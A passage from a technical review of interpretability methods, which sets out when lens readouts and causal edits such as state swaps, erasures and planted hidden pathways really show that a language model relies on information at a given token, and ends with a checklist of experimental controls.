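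### From "the lens shows it" to "the model relies on it"

Anyone who infers from a readout that the model relies on a concept at that token assumes four things:

1. The word ranks high because the state contains the concept.
2. The concept is in a form that later computation can use.
3. Later computation reads it from this token at this layer.
4. The answer depends on what that computation reads.

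Each can fail. A word can rank high for some other reason, as "Illinois" did on the Dallas question.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found information that was present in a model's state but that the model could not use. They studied small looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly. The model receives a starting entity and a list of relations, and follows the relations one by one to a final entity. Liang and colleagues replaced the state of the relation due next with that relation's state from two passes later, after the model had used it. The model then skipped that relation. At the 14th step, beyond the lengths in training, accuracy fell to 9.4%. Adding a single direction, the average difference between unused and used states, restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without any edit. A random direction of equal length had no effect. An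 average direction could hardly have supplied the particular missing relation, so the used state must still have contained it.

The third assumption fails at the "Dallas" token, where "Texas" is easiest to read after the model has stopped using it. "Texas" becomes the J-lens's top word there only at layer 28, but changing that token no longer affects the answer from layer 25 on.

The fourth assumption fails in the few-shot task with athletes, where the model read more than its answer depended on. Mismatching the athletes and their sports did little harm.

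### Words the J-lens does not show

A model may also be using a concept that a lens doesn't show. *MicroLens* gave Gemma-3-4B five worked examples of a task and then a new word. The study tried to change the answer by swapping lens directions at that word or by replacing the word's whole state with one copied from a prompt containing a different word.

| Task | J-lens swap succeeds | Copying the whole state succeeds |
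|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 95% |
| Word to its antonym | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 88% |

Logit-lens directions did only slightly better on the last two tasks, succeeding 6% and 7% of the time. The copies show that the states contained the necessary information, so the lenses failed to pick it out.

The J-lens ranks a country first or second at its own token from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranks the words in the antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own tokens. The researchers attribute the difference to the J-lens's averaging over texts, which favours words with a consistent effect, such as the name "France". "Flat" has 24 senses in WordNet, a dictionary database, while "decorative" has one. The effects of "flat" differ between texts about tyres, apartments and music. Words with more senses tended to rank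 worse, with correlations of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translation. But common words also tend to have more senses, so comparing equally common words would be a better test.

Context settles which sense a word has at around layer 16, which may be too late for an edit. Replacing "undue" with "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. This was the only one of 100 antonym pairs for which the swap ever worked. Before layer 18, the J-lens shows formatting tokens at both words, and from layer 21 later tokens already have the information. "Comfortable" enters the J-lens's top five only at layer 23, after the information has reached later tokens, so no layer is suitable for swapping it. Before relying on a J-lens swap, a researcher should check that the lens shows the original word at its own token.

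### Influence without stored content

A token can matter to an answer without containing the information the answer needs. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B copies a name from its prompt. They put 100 names, half of them one token long and half two, into five templates. One template introduces a friend by name, such as Orwell, and then asks for the friend's name.

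To cut the context tokens off from the name, they set those tokens' attention weights on it to zero after the softmax, which left the weights on all other tokens unchanged. The final token could still attend to the name directly, which might seem enough for copying.

Often it wasn't. Almost half the time, the model identified the right person but in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". Many answers were wrong altogether in two templates, the friend template and one that asks which item in a list is a person's name. Given a list with "Nobel" and "mouse", the model answered "Mouse".

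In those two templates, the final token's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers, while in the other three it had hardly changed. When He and colleagues restored the lost attention, almost all answers named the right person again, though not always in the exact words. The context tokens had been increasing the final token's attention to the name. An attribution with frozen attention weights would miss this effect.

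The context tokens might also have stored the name and passed it on. To test this, He and colleagues let the context tokens attend to the name but blocked the final token from doing so. Almost every answer was then wrong. They conclude that context tokens generally do not store the name. But the test shows only that the final token could not retrieve the name from them, so a probe might still find it there even though the model does not use it.

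He and colleagues report one exception. The model recovered the name more often when a fitting description, such as "a physicist", followed "Einstein", though it still failed in most cases. Descriptions of other people did not help, and "a human" helped very little. They infer that a correct, closely associated description can store the name. They think the model could not have guessed the name because many people are physicists, but a model asked to name a physicist may well say "Einstein". Running the same prompts with a placeholder instead of the name would show how often the model guesses it.

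### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Gemma-3-4B was asked to think step by step and name the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. It writes "Australia" in its reasoning before it gives the answer. But by layer 25 of the model's 34, "Canberra" is already the J-lens's top word at the question mark. The model's state at the question mark can't depend on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

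*MicroLens* repeated this check on 400 questions, 100 of each type, and kept those the model answered correctly. It counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning. For comparison, it scored a plausible wrong answer the same way.

| Type of question | Answered correctly | Readable, logit lens | Readable, J-lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
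| Retrieval (one fact) | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop (two facts) | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial (deduction, tracking a changing state) | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

Searching every layer and token gives a word many chances to rank first. The wrong answers had the same chances but rarely ranked first, except on ordering puzzles, so the breadth of the search does not explain the result for the other three types.

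The study made no edits, so it is unknown whether the model uses these early answers. The early answer might determine the final one, with the written steps adding nothing. The model might instead work the answer out again through the steps, or do both. The researchers propose swapping the answer at the question's tokens to see whether the reasoning changes or only the conclusion does. The study also kept only correct answers, which probably favours questions easy enough for the model to answer at once.

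On ordering puzzles, the model appears to find the answer while writing its steps. This is plausible, but the antonym results are a reason for caution, since the answer could already be present in a form that neither lens shows.

### Does the model use its map of a grid?

A pattern can be striking, readable and closely tied to task success, and still have a simpler cause. In "In-Context Learning of Representations" (*ICLR*), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk on the grid, where each word neighbours the one before it. The model had to continue with a valid neighbour.

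With enough text, the model's states came to form a map. Park and colleagues averaged the layer-26 states for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot looked like the grid. To measure this, they used

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all pairs of neighbouring words i and j

where hᵢ is the average state for word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the grid's structure and then uses it to predict.

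ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler account. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple", which is always a valid move, so no map is necessary. In the experiments, removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30. Removing 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85.

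The map survived the removal of the induction heads, so it was still readable in a model that had lost much of its ability to do the task. It disappeared when the previous-token heads were missing. These heads add information about the previous word to each state, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's state therefore becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours:

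mixed vector of word i = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i

The ICLR Blogposts article applied this formula once to random vectors, and the plot showed a clear grid. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. If we treat them as exactly so, and each word has four neighbours, then after mixing, the cosine similarity is 0.4 between neighbours, 0.1 between words that touch diagonally, and 0 between words three steps apart. Mixing therefore gives words that are close on the grid similar vectors, without any computation that uses the grid.

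This account doesn't explain why the map becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text. The formula also leaves out the way real heads transform what they copy. Park and colleagues had considered copying as an explanation and rejected it, because accuracy did not rise as it would if the model needed to see a word only once or twice to succeed. Their argument rules out perfect recall, but not an imperfect copying circuit that improves with repetition.

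In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome erased the three dimensions that best captured the map across ten runs, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Erasing three random dimensions had no effect. Also removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads, on top of erasing the map's dimensions, lowered accuracy to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how these heads help. But if the map comes from mixing, the same dimensions also record which word came before. Induction heads need that record to find their match, so erasing those dimensions would also lower the accuracy of a model that only copies.

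Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model does both. They interleaved walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same words, and found the two maps in perpendicular sets of dimensions. Simple copying, they argue, would have blended them. They also copied the final token's state from a run on one graph into a run on the other and computed

effect = (patched − original) / (source − original)

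where each term is the model's preference for the source run's graph. An effect of 1 means that the preference transferred fully. For moves that never occurred in the receiving text, the effect reached 2.0 at layer 30. But such moves could have occurred in the source text, where induction heads could have copied them into the state before the transplant.

The other experiment is less open to this objection. Adding the average difference between grid states and ring states to new ring prompts recovered 45% of the difference in preference, while two control directions had almost no effect. Shifting predictions for particular unseen moves this way was much harder. So far, the evidence for copying is more direct than the evidence for using the map, which is suggestive. Distinguishing between them requires a task that copying can't solve.

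### The same map, first unused and then used

Lepori and colleagues devised such a task. After the random walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule that pairs each word with the word two steps away in a fixed direction, then asks for a new case. These pairs are never adjacent in the walk, so recalling what followed a word is not enough. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters encoded the grid in their states during the walk but made little use of it, reaching only about 40% accuracy on the 4×4 grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

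A short gap in the text could also keep the model from using the map. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to continue it in its reply, a few formatting tokens separated the two. The model's predictions were much worse than when it continued the walk directly, although the map was just as good.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, got models to use the map by putting up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with its own random walk and placement of the words. Accuracy rose on all five kinds of grid in all three Qwen3 models they tested in detail. The map did not become more readable. Probes trained separately for each number of solved problems identified neighbouring words about equally well, and the energy hardly changed.

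Matsutani and colleagues removed the dimensions that encoded the map and compared the damage with that from removing equally many unrelated dimensions. The extra damage was greater when the prompt contained solved problems, so the model was using the map more, although the map was just as readable without them.

The map also moved, as probes trained on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without them. A probe trained on one kind of prompt may therefore miss the same content in another. The move coincided with greater use of the map, but this does not establish that one caused the other. Matsutani and colleagues say that the map explains only part of the improvement, since the solved problems can also teach shortcuts such as ruling out certain candidates.

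### What interventions can get wrong

An edit can put the model in a state that no real text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that the same problem arises for almost any shape, and they found that three common kinds of edit produced unnatural states. They also note that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15.

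An edit that adds an unnatural part v to the state can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W and Wv = 0, v doesn't affect the layer's result. The danger is that the edit activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural text never activates. The model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

To find out whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added units of the form

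activation = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly higher than u · x on any of the test prompts. Such a unit is inactive on every unedited prompt, but an edit can activate it. Switching the planted units off then shows which successful edits depended on them.

Checking that an edited state is close to real ones did not work as a safeguard against misleading edits. Liu and Chen tested whether two distance measures gave larger values to edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism than to genuine successes, with 0.5 as the chance score. On a task with gendered pronouns, the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading edits tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. J-lens swaps on factual questions change a state by only 1–5% of its length, but these results suggest that a small change is not in itself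 a reason to trust the swaps.

A check later in the network did better. Liu and Chen kept each later MLP neuron within the range it covers in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

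Edits that researchers optimise for success need the most suspicion. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until swaps along it give the expected answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the kinds visible in single neurons, 81–100% of the method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. J-lens directions do not come from such a search, though researchers still choose the layer and strength. *MicroLens* tested the choice of layer in its few-shot experiments by picking the layer on half the pairs and scoring the other half. The success rates changed by at most 5 percentage points.

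In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on subject–verb agreement did, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. As far as this check can detect, the problem seems rare for ordinary edits.

The replacement value also matters because, as Wong and colleagues point out, the contrasting prompt essentially defines the task under test. Replacing the hidden state at "Dallas" with one from a question about Oakland changes the answer, because Oakland is in California. Using one from a question about Houston should leave the answer as "Austin", because Dallas and Houston are both in Texas. A researcher who tried only Houston might conclude that the model doesn't use the hidden state at "Dallas".

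Content can also look unused because the model compensates for its erasure. Matsutani and colleagues expected other dimensions to restore the map after a single erasure, so they retrained the probe and erased again, for 20 rounds. They also compared the results with erasing unrelated dimensions, which accounts for some of the compensation because the model can compensate for both kinds of erasure.

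### Checks for a claim about context

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a circuit comes from several interventions that agree. Restoring the state should restore the behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the result should hold on new examples. For the claim that a model relies on a piece of context at a certain token, the cases above suggest these checks:

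- Name the layer, the token, the kind of prompt and the output that the claim covers.
- Check that the lens does not rank plausible wrong words just as high.
- Predict the new answer before making the edit. Many kinds of damage can spoil an answer, but few produce "Sacramento".
- Compare the edit with a random one of the same size and with copying the whole state.
- Try more than one replacement value, on prompts that played no part in choosing the layer or strength.
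- If the edit does nothing, consider compensation, a poor direction or a layer after the handoff before calling the content unused.
- Look for a simpler mechanism, such as copying, and test a case where it predicts a different answer.
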